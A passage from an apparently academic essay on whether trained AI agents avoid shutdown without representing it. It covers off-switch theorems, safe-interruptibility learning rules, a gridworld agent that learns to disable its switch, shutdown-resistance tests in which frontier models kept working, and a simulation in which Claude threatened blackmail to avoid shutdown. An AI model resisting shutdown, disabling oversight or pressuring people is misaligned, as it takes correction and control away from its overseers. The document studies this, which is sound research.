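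The result fails if the new environment contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but has an exit. Gunter and colleagues construct such a state, in which the agent can take an action that earns a tiny reward and has a tiny chance of returning it to ordinary activity. They redirect every route to shutdown into this look-alike and prove that near-optimal policies never shut down, however small the change. In fact no policy could, because the real shutdown state can no longer be reached. The agent can only choose whether to stay in the look-alike, and an optimal agent takes the exit. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and compare it to behaviour that researchers saw in digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and evolve. The comparison supports step 3, since selection presumably produced the behaviour in those organisms without any of them having a plan.

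Their second result requires no reward function or goal. It applies to any fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its internal encoding of the situation, including a language model that has finished training. They prove that the probability of eventually shutting down can't drop suddenly when the environment or the inputs change slightly, though it can jump up. The limit on how fast this probability can fall depends on how quickly the system normally shuts down. With a single shutdown state, the limit is 6 per unit of their distance between environments if the system has a 50% chance of shutting down at each step. At a 1% chance, it is 10,100 per unit, so a change of one hundred-thousandth of a unit could lower the probability by up to about ten percentage points.

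Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may be too weak to be useful. They also count a system as safe if it resists shutdown for a while but shuts down later. They expect the guarantee to weaken as models improve, because more capable models will better distinguish tests from real use, and their internal encodings of the two will be further apart.

### What the predictions ask of the agent

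The theorems can be applied to trained systems in two ways without assuming that the systems pursue their training reward. In Turner's surviving reading, the system plans with a utility function of its own. In Krakovna and Kramar's, it learns a goal from training. Both suppose that the agent has goals, so both describe something much richer than the two-entry card.

The second supposition needs care because the proof uses only the agent's behaviour. A policy can be optimal for a reward function without containing one, and Krakovna accepted in discussion that her argument doesn't depend on the network storing the goal explicitly. But the agent also has to act well for that goal in places it has never visited, and, as with retargetable training, that rules out a card. An agent could do this by relying on similarities to situations it has met before, if those similarities happen to be a good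 guide, but an agent with a model that includes the route to shutdown would do it more reliably.

The assumptions that let the theorems predict what a trained agent will do in a new situation also make it likely that the agent represents shutdown. Making the predictions stronger therefore weakens the evidence that systems can avoid shutdown without representing it. Turner replies to Ngo that a capable agent can see that most goals favour staying on, but an agent that sees this has also represented shutdown.

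This doesn't affect a narrower version of step 3, because a planner with a learned goal still needs no concept of control. Such a planner might resist being switched off even if a developer looked inside it and found no quantity that represents power.

### Systems without goals of their own

Even when a system has no internal goal, the theorems describe how training pushes it. In the REINFORCE example, the average change in x is proportional to the difference in reward between going right and going left. Once the agent has learned to choose well at the junction, the sign of this difference shows which side a reward function favours, and the theorems are about how many reward functions favour each side. If the difference favours staying on and the agent keeps visiting both sides, training makes staying on a habit. This explanation doesn't require a goal, but it holds only in states where the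 agent trained.

The prediction is weaker still if a system's choices depend on something other than results. Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself, and so may not seek it even when it would serve their goals. He suggests that if agents are as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it, they might still be more likely on balance to choose power, but the instrumental argument predicts their behaviour less well. Developers can make dislike more likely by training systems to refuse certain acts, and Tarsney allows that such values could predictably keep real systems from seeking power.

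A goalless system's behaviour in states it didn't train in depends on which features of a situation its training tied to which actions. For example, the robot that steers away from red lights would avoid a new off-switch only if the switch had a red light.

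## What learners without a model learn about being switched off

A habit of steering away from red lights is about the simplest form of shutdown avoidance. Learners without an environment model can also learn the more complex habit of going out of their way to disable an off switch, and researchers have trained a network that does this.

### A detour that disables the switch

Suppose a robot starts each run two steps from a goal, with a corridor in between. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Half the time, an operator switches the robot off in the corridor, which ends the run with no reward. The robot can first step onto a button that disables the switch. This adds one step, but the robot then always reaches the goal. The discount rate is 0.9.

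A Q-learner estimates the value of each action by averaging over the outcomes it experiences. While the off-switch works, going forward from the corridor earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its estimated value settles around 0.5. Entering the corridor directly is one step earlier, so its value is discounted to around 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Once the learner has stepped on the button, going forward always earns 1, so stepping onto the button, two steps earlier, is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The learner picks the action with the higher value and so disables its off-switch on every run.

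Nothing in the table represents a switch, an operator or being off. The table does have to record whether the learner has pressed the button, but not what the button does. Without separate rows for the corridor before and after pressing, the learner would average the two cases, and the detour would look like a wasted step.

The learner disables the switch only if the operator uses it often enough. If the operator intervenes with probability p, the direct route is worth 0.9 × (1 − p), which is less than the detour's 0.81 only when p is above 0.1. In general, the threshold is 1 − γ, so a learner with a discount rate of 0.99 would take the detour whenever the chance of shutdown is above 1%.

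The habit also depends on practice. A learner that never tries the button learns nothing about it, and the operator goes on stopping half of its runs. Suppose that after training, an engineer disconnects the old button and installs a working one elsewhere. The table still sends the robot to the old button, but that route is now worth 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, less than the 0.45 it would get by ignoring buttons. If the robot keeps learning, it will eventually stop going to the old button, but it can find the new one only by chance.

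### Which learning rules ignore interruptions

The developer can stop the robot from taking the detour without touching the switch, by deleting from the training data every step where the operator intervenes. The robot's number for going forward from the corridor is then based only on successful attempts and rises to 1. Its number for the direct route is 0.9, more than the detour's 0.81, so it walks straight into the corridor. The operator still stops it half the time, but these interventions no longer affect its numbers.

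In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong worked out in general which learning rules ignore interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

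Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's policy instead of an event in its environment. If π(a|s) is the probability that the robot's own policy takes action a in state s, and π_INT is the policy that the operator imposes, the robot acts with probabilities

θI(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a|s).

I(s) is between 0 and 1 and marks the states that call for an interruption, and θ caps how often the interruption happens. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, its own policy approaches the one that would be optimal if it were never interrupted again.

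Q-learning meets this definition because its targets ignore what the robot actually does in the next state, so a forced action there doesn't lower the value of the previous step. A related rule called Sarsa uses its estimated value for the action the robot actually takes next, so forced actions affect its averages. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, using a counterexample with a discount rate of 0.5 and a choice between a course worth 1.8 and one worth 2. The better course passes through a state where an interruption makes the robot lose a reward. If interruptions happen there at least half the time, that course is worth at most 1.75, and Sarsa permanently settles on the other one. They also prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it is updated with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

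These results show that, in the corridor, much depends on how the shutdown is recorded. Suppose the operator stops the robot by forcing it to stand still until the run ends.

| How the training data treat the switch | Going directly | Detour to the button | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the end of the run, with no reward | 0.45 | 0.81 | Disable the switch |
| Developer deletes the interrupted steps | 0.9 | 0.81 | Go directly |
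| As a forced "stand still" action, with Q-learning | 0.9 | 0.81 | Go directly |
| As a forced "stand still" action, with Sarsa | 0.45 | 0.81 | Disable the switch |

Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories from the data is also likely to bias learning. If the operator stops the robot only when the corridor is blocked, for example, the remaining data come only from days when it was clear, and the robot learns that the corridor is always passable.

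Deleting interrupted runs also fails for some learning rules. In REINFORCE, an interrupted run earns no reward and produces no update, so deleting it changes nothing. Only half of the attempts at the direct route succeed, so the average push towards it is proportional to 0.45, against 0.81 for the detour. Versions that subtract an expected reward from the total do learn from failed runs, so deletion matters there. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison similarly warn that turning off learning when someone presses the red button may not help if the press also ends the trial, because ending it limits the reward the agent can collect. They propose moving the interrupted agent into a simulation where it continues to collect reward.

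Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other. The learner must also keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can become certain only gradually. They left open whether policy-search methods such as REINFORCE could easily be made safely interruptible. They also proved that interruptions need not bias even an idealised planning agent, which no computer could run, that works from a model consistent with everything it has seen. Having a model of its environment therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist interruption, and the Q-learner in the corridor resists it without one.

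### The off-switch gridworld

A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues tested the prediction on neural networks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Their off-switch environment is a small grid representing a warehouse, where the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. The direct path to the goal crosses a corridor tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the run ends at 100 steps. A button off that path disables the tile.

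*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, reports that the direct path takes 8 steps and the detour takes 12. The direct path scores 42 if nothing freezes the agent, and the detour scores 38. A frozen run scores −100, so the direct path averages −29. The reward function therefore strongly favours taking the detour to press the button. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, so they also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts only the runs without an interruption. The direct path scores 4 points higher than the detour on that measure.

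The researchers trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each, using 20 random starting points per agent and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. A2C is a policy-gradient method that learns from the actions its own policy takes. Rainbow extends DQN and so is related to Q-learning. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicted, but only after some adjustments. When the tile froze the agent, the training data had to record the action the environment forced on it ("up"), not the one the network had proposed ("left"). The researchers also switched off Rainbow's multi-step updates, which would have made its targets depend on the actions the agent actually took.

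An update rule that doesn't account for forced actions also doesn't account for the agent's own future mistakes. In another environment from the same paper, the agent can drink whisky for 5 extra points, but 90% of its moves are then random and it struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow drinks the whisky because its updates assume that it will act well afterwards. The same network with a Sarsa update learns to avoid the whisky.

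The A2C result is direct evidence for the weakest version of the claim, though these agents are old and very small, with two hidden layers of 100 units each. A2C learned to disable its off-switch without being given a model, a plan or a concept of shutdown. Leike and colleagues didn't look inside the network, so it could in principle have formed such a concept, but another of their tests suggests that it hadn't learned anything so general. In that test, Rainbow and A2C both learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. When the bridge was moved by one cell, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, and some agents ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole run. Leike and colleagues report no test with the button moved, but agents like these would probably do no better there than the table in the corridor.

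The Rainbow result is a problem for premise 4, the claim that real training is close enough to the theorems' assumptions. The optimal policy for the environment with its freezing tile would lead us to predict that the agent presses the button. Rainbow instead gives up 67 points per run on average. Its policy is close to optimal only for a world without interruptions, where there is no shutdown to avoid. Whether a theorem about optimal policies applies to a trained agent can therefore depend on which action the training code records.

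### Deep agents and overrides since 2025

Engineers still face that choice. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) uses PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train a network to steer drones while supervisors take control for part of some runs. During an override, the drone carries out the supervisor's action, but the algorithm's updates use the probability of the action the network proposed. This is the reverse of the change that made Rainbow indifferent. Unless the designers exclude the overridden steps, the updates credit or penalize the network's proposal for the consequences of the supervisor's action. The algorithm also sets a flag if a supervisor controlled the previous step, which gives the network a direct signal of interruption that the table in the corridor lacked.

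*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way a learned value could lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Suppose the developer's goal is for the agent to switch itself off. Steps towards the switch then have value as means. If the agent confuses value with reward, it collects something like reward just for being close to the switch, and it may stay on to keep collecting. For example, if switching off earns 1, standing next to the switch might also have a value of 1. An agent with a discount rate of 0.9 that treats this value as a reward on every step would count 10 for standing there forever and only 1 for switching off. The paper offers this as a possible mechanism. It is an odd one, since the agent would avoid shutdown because it was trained to value it. Omohundro had treated the goal of switching oneself off as an exception to his argument.

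Current safety advice relies less on making agents indifferent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanism. It recommends building the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. In the corridor, this would mean removing the button. The robot would still record 0.45 for the direct route, but it would have no better option to learn.

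### Planning inside a model-free network

The table in the corridor has no model because it has nowhere to store one. A large neural network has room, and training could produce something in it that works like a model even if no programmer built one in. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found this in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

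The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, which keeps an internal grid with the same layout as the board and runs several rounds of calculation before each move. It learned by a model-free method over 250 million steps of play. Earlier researchers had noticed that such networks solve more puzzles if they get extra time before moving. This looks like planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behavior.

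Bush and colleagues say a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. To look for plans, they chose two concepts that a Sokoban planner might use for each square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also take the value "never". They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a concept from a network's internal activity. Each probe had just 160 adjustable numbers and used one square's activity at a time. The probes still did far better than similar ones that were given only the board, so the network held information about these concepts in a form that a very simple classifier could read.

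When the researchers drew the decoded directions on the board, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. Forcing the agent to wait five steps before moving gave the network 15 extra rounds of calculation, and the decoded plans matched its later moves better with each round.

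The strongest evidence comes from changing the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with patterns from untrained probes.

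| Share of puzzles solved by the long route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the player, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Redirecting the player, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirecting a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Redirecting a box, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is close to a textbook case of representation by Shea's standard, because the internal states match facts about what will happen on the board and the network uses them to choose its moves. Attempts to redirect a box by changing the first layer's activity succeeded only a little over half the time, so the two concepts don't capture everything the network does.

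Work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, supports the finding. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network contains a plan that can be used to predict its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it extra time to calculate, and training rewards this. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered such a network and found that some of its connections encode how each action changes a position, which they describe as part of a learned transition model. A network trained by a model-free method may therefore still contain a model.

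This supports premise 4, because a network that compares routes by where they lead is closer to the theorems' decision-makers than a table of habits is, and should be able to act competently in places where it hasn't trained. Bush and colleagues report plans that adapt to puzzles with extra boxes, or with walls that appear and disappear. But the same result weakens the inference from model-free training to a lack of representation. If such a network learned to disable an off-switch, it might be because it had worked out that its route could end in the corridor.

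The Sokoban network represents future pushes, but nobody has shown that it represents power, in the sense of how many options a position leaves open. The researchers didn't probe for that. Sokoban is also unusually well suited to planning, since its rules are local and the network's internal grid matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simple Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but they say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

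### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also perform very well with a much poorer model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions between points on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. It found the shortest possible route 97% of the time for pairs of start and destination that it had never seen together. Its next turn was almost always legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activity 91% of the time.

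Vafa and colleagues then tested whether these abilities rested on a consistent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The network often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other, scoring 0.10 on a test where a true map scores 1. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the output of a related network trained on random routes. This map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding errors at the same rate to directions from the true map produced a reconstruction much closer to the real city, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

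They also forced random detours on the networks. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn and then let it carry on.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

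The network trained on random routes had seen far more of the odd situations that detours create. It also did better on the consistency test, though it still scored only 0.50. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves on it, but one trained on artificial games did not.

This result casts doubt on the argument that an agent which acts well in states it has never seen must have a good grasp of how its world works. The shortest-route network handled unseen journeys almost perfectly, even though its internal map was incoherent. The result doesn't contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues about world models, because a network that gets lost after a detour isn't competent enough for the theorem to cover it. A capable system could therefore sit somewhere between the card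 and the planner, with enough structure to generalise to similar cases but too little to cope with a change. The comparison with reinforcement learning is indirect, because these networks learned to continue sequences rather than to maximise a reward.

For premise 4, this means that high performance in training doesn't show that an agent will act like an optimal policy elsewhere. An agent like the shortest-route network might reliably avoid shutdown in the settings it trained in, yet walk into the off switch if someone moved it a few metres. That failure would be good evidence that the agent had avoided shutdown without a usable model of it, but the agent would also be easy to switch off.

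The detour results also affect how much we should trust the probes in the Sokoban work. A probe could read the taxi's location from the taxi network quite accurately even though the network's map was incoherent, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) likewise warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a network's world model is sound. Bush and colleagues' interventions partly address this problem by showing that the Sokoban network uses what the probes find, but they don't show that its model would pass the consistency test. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes another check, training a network further on many small artificial datasets to see whether it extrapolates as the true world model would.

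None of these studies combined the two kinds of experiment, though doing so would be simple in outline. A researcher could train a Sokoban-style network in thousands of warehouses, with the off-switch and its button in different places, then test it in new ones. If it still went to the button, probes and interventions could show whether it did so by predicting that the corridor tile might stop it. The taxi results suggest that how varied the training is would matter a great deal. A network trained in a single warehouse could rely on a habit, as A2C probably did, while one that had to find the button in every new layout would benefit from representing the switch.

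## What language-model agents can and cannot show

Unlike the Sokoban network, which had to form any concepts it used from scratch, frontier AI agents start with concepts that people have already put into words. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, much of it from the internet, and then train it further, partly with reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and finish tasks. In Tarsney's description of how such a model becomes an agent, a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the results back to the model.

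Language-model agents are far more capable than any learner described so far, so they seem the obvious place to test whether real systems seek power without representing it. They meet some of the theorems' assumptions much better than they meet others.

The results about optimal policies assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. A language-model agent sees only a transcript, which contains its instructions, its own output and the results of its commands. A researcher could treat the transcript as the state. Each possible finished transcript would then be a separate ending, and an agent that let someone switch it off early would give up nearly all of them. Staying on would therefore be optimal for the great majority of reward functions, but only if the reward functions considered score every transcript separately. In practice, developers reward a few features, such as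 whether a program passes its tests.

The theorems also don't describe the habits a system has before training on reward begins. Turner and Tadepalli's version can allow for such habits as long as the whole procedure stays retargetable, but a language model's habits may treat shutdown differently from other outcomes. Stories about machines that fight for survival push the model toward resisting shutdown, while safety training pushes it toward accepting shutdown.

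Of the assumptions, language-model agents best meet the one that requires broad competence at reaching different outcomes. They can keep a server running or shut it down, depending on the user's request. This makes them poor examples for step 3, since a system that can do either on request must contain something that distinguishes the two outcomes.

### Retargeting by prompt

A prompt retargets the same trained network while it is running, without the retraining needed to retarget an agent by changing its reward. Like the planner that takes a list of utilities, the network must already be able to reach each target outcome.

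Both kinds of retargeting fit the theorem. Suppose a language-model agent in the four-ending world receives one of four instructions, "go to off", "go to A", "go to B" or "go to C", and always obeys. Exchanging "off" with each of the other names in turn makes the agent three-fold retargetable, so it stays on for three instructions in four. This result is nearly trivial, because the agent goes where the user sends it and three of the four destinations aren't "off".

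"Most prompts" has no meaning until someone decides which prompts to count. Nearly all strings of a thousand characters are gibberish, and even the orbit of a sensible prompt can contain odd ones. For example, swapping the two outcomes in "go to A, but let the operator switch you off at any time" gives "go to off, but let the operator send you to A at any time", which nobody would write. Most prompts that people do write probably set a task without mentioning shutdown, and being switched off halfway would interrupt nearly all of those tasks. But a developer can add a sentence about shutdown to every conversation, so the number of such tasks doesn't determine how often the agent will resist shutdown.

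Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much a short suffix added to the prompt changes the answers of open models from the Qwen3 family. He used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about shutdown evasion, self-replication, deception and similar behaviour. A separate language model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed such behaviour. One suffix told the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. "Base" models have only learned to predict text, "Instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions, and "Thinking" models have learned to reason at length. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

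| Model | Suffix encouraging the behaviour | Suffix forbidding it |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The models trained to follow instructions moved the most, which suggests that the gap mainly measures obedience. Two suffixes are too few to establish a majority, and Hoscilowicz gives no rates for the scenarios without a suffix, so the results don't show what these models do by default. They also don't settle whether training for long reasoning strengthens the tendency. The Thinking models scored higher than the Instruct models in three of the four comparisons, but one of those differences is a single answer, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into gaps of a few points.

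### Shutdown tests and the ambiguity reply

In the best-known test of whether models allow shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

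Explicit instructions changed these rates greatly. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if this interfered with their task left Grok 4's rate at 67%. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced its rate to 2%.

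One reply is that the models were unsure which of two instructions to follow. Thorstad reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to comply, which was to keep requesting problems. The models still complied when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, which involved no serious harm, and that most of the persistent cases came from one of the thirteen models.

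Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a related criticism of the whole field in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into anecdotes and neglected controls. They suggest repeating scheming tests with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers as often over desserts as over shutdown, its behavior in the shutdown tests needs no special explanation.

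The ambiguity reply is a strong objection to the idea that these models have a fixed drive to survive, but a weaker one to instrumental convergence. Shutdown would stop a model from finishing its list, so the theory predicts that it will resist. Once the instructions rank shutdown above the list, complying serves the model's goal, much as swapping the rewards of "off" and A changes what a planner does. Grok 4's 67% resistance rate is also hard to explain by ambiguity alone, since the instruction it ignored addressed the conflict directly.

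Neither explanation supports step 3. The agents in the off-switch gridworld learned their detour from thousands of runs. These models read a sentence about a shutdown that hadn't happened yet and acted on it. A fixed habit could produce that behavior only if something in the sentence triggered it. The word "shutdown" might be such a trigger, like the red light that the robot steers away from, but these models can also explain in detail what shutdown is, who can order it and why an agent might avoid it.

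A model may be able to explain shutdown without using that knowledge when it resists, just as drivers who know the speed limit may slow down at a bend out of habit. So the experiments don't show that the models resist because they represent shutdown. If a model would resist in 90% of runs whether it used its concept of shutdown or had the concept but acted from habit, then a 90% resistance rate favours neither explanation. The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether such text reflects the computation behind an answer, and they describe an experiment in which models often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answers.

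### Imitating what people write

Another explanation does not rely on the theorems. People have written a great deal about deceiving others, gathering resources and clinging to power, and Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model trained on this text could copy and generalise those strategies. They compare a language model to an actor who improvises a convincing gangster, from whose performance the audience learns little about how the actor behaves off stage.

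Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on different text. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. The bad option was always one that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Some questions came from articles whose scenarios the synthetic documents also covered, and others came from textbooks that the documents left out.

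| Training text | Bad option chosen, article questions | Bad option chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give the bad option half the time, so the 45% isn't evidence of a strong preference for power. The differences between rows, however, show that the text about AI that a model is trained on affects which option it picks. The effect lasted through later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The figures in the table come from models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so no reward function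 for completing tasks can explain them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached a similar conclusion about a more dramatic case. In a 2025 simulation, it gave Claude access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether faulty rewards had encouraged this and concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Most of that training had used ordinary conversations, without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character in such a story would.

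They found that bad behaviour in a related test was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI, none written to be about blackmail, reduced bad behaviour. With a larger set of such stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's earlier *Agentic Misalignment* reported that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. This fits the role-playing explanation less well, because a model playing a role should misbehave more readily when it takes the situation to be a test, although a model continuing a thriller might also write a character who takes the danger seriously.

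If language models seek power by imitating human text, the counting theorems don't explain the behaviour, but the models still represent shutdown. The reasons for the behaviour belonged to the people who wrote the text, which puts a model in a similar position to Dennett's birds and may make imitation look like power-seeking without representation. But to continue a story about a machine facing shutdown, the model has to keep track of which character is the machine, who can switch it off and what might stop them, and it uses this information to choose its next words.

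A further result from Kutasov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts of AI systems refusing to misbehave in situations much like the test, and the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also gave good reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%. Three million tokens (word fragments) of conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. A two-entry card can't learn to leave its off-switch alone from advice given to somebody else. For advice to carry over into action, the two must share some internal machinery, most likely a general grasp of the situation.

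### Looking for shutdown inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity directly. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. He argues that capable agents will treat human override as a cost, but he assumes agents that can reason about their goals and about the people able to revoke them. His argument therefore doesn't support step 3, even if it is sound.

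Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried to detect and change how a very small language model handles shutdown. The model was given short scenarios and chose between accepting a shutdown and keeping a process running. A classifier used the model's internal activity to distinguish shutdown scenarios from others. On new kinds of scenario, it caught 72 of 96 shutdown cases and raised 8 false alarms.

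That shows that the network contains information about shutdown, which is unsurprising for a model reading text about shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues warn against a similar inference. Being able to sort indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't give a network information about whether its own computer is indoors.

Davaripour calculated which change in the network's activity would most favour one answer over the other, and used it to push the model towards accepting shutdown. This altered 2 of the 84 eligible responses in the final test. Both scenarios concerned the model's own shutdown, and the model had already accepted it when the two options appeared in the opposite order. Davaripour says the results don't establish a motive for self-preservation. They also don't establish a representation that guides the choice. His method looks for whatever changes the answer, which could be something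 as shallow as a preference for option A, and he didn't compare it with an equal number of attempts using a random direction.

The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence of representation than the Sokoban study, where changing the network's record of a route changed the route it took. By Shea's standard, the classifier is evidence that internal states match the world, but there is little evidence that the agent uses that match.

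### A test that would separate the explanations

Two findings would support step 3 for capable systems. One is that a model still avoids shutdown after researchers remove its representation of shutdown. The other is that a model avoids shutdown even though researchers have shown that it never had such a representation.

Researchers need to check that removing a representation has worked. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), a direction in a network's activity that controls a behaviour is usually required to cause the behaviour when added and suppress it when removed. To apply this to a model's understanding of shutdown, researchers could ask it questions that depend on knowing what is running, such as which of two servers will reply after a power cut, and look for directions that change the answers both when added and when removed. They would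 then remove those directions while the model did a job in which it had been avoiding shutdown. If it could no longer answer the questions but still avoided shutdown, the avoidance wouldn't depend on the representation they had found. They would also remove random directions of the same size to check whether the intervention had just damaged the model.

Testing for imitation needs a different control, because the word "shutdown" is already associated with stories about machines being switched off. Researchers could use reinforcement learning to train a model in simulated jobs where an event with an invented name ends its work. Only the event's consequences would link it to being switched off, so imitation would predict different behavior from the other explanations.

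| Change | Copying stories | Planning around shutdown | Habit without representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the invented name from the start | Little avoidance | Avoids the event | Avoids the event |
| Remove the representation of the event | Avoidance falls | Avoidance falls | Avoidance continues |
| Cause the event in a new way, and let the model find out | Depends on the wording | Adapts | Fails until retrained |

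Only the last column would be power-seeking without representation, and its final entry shows how limited that would be. The same procedure could test for a concept of control by checking whether the model uses any estimate of how many options a situation leaves open. A model's behavior might depend on its representation of shutdown but not on that estimate. This would support the narrower version of step 3, which a planner with an "off" state satisfies.

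*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a useful control for tests that have to use ordinary words. A model compares the performance of a deployed system with that of a possible replacement, once in the role of the deployed system, once as the replacement and once as a neutral arbiter. If its verdict on the same figures changes with its role, the figures can't explain the change. The design isolates the effect of the role, but it can't separate a preference for survival from imitation, because a model playing a part would also change its verdict.

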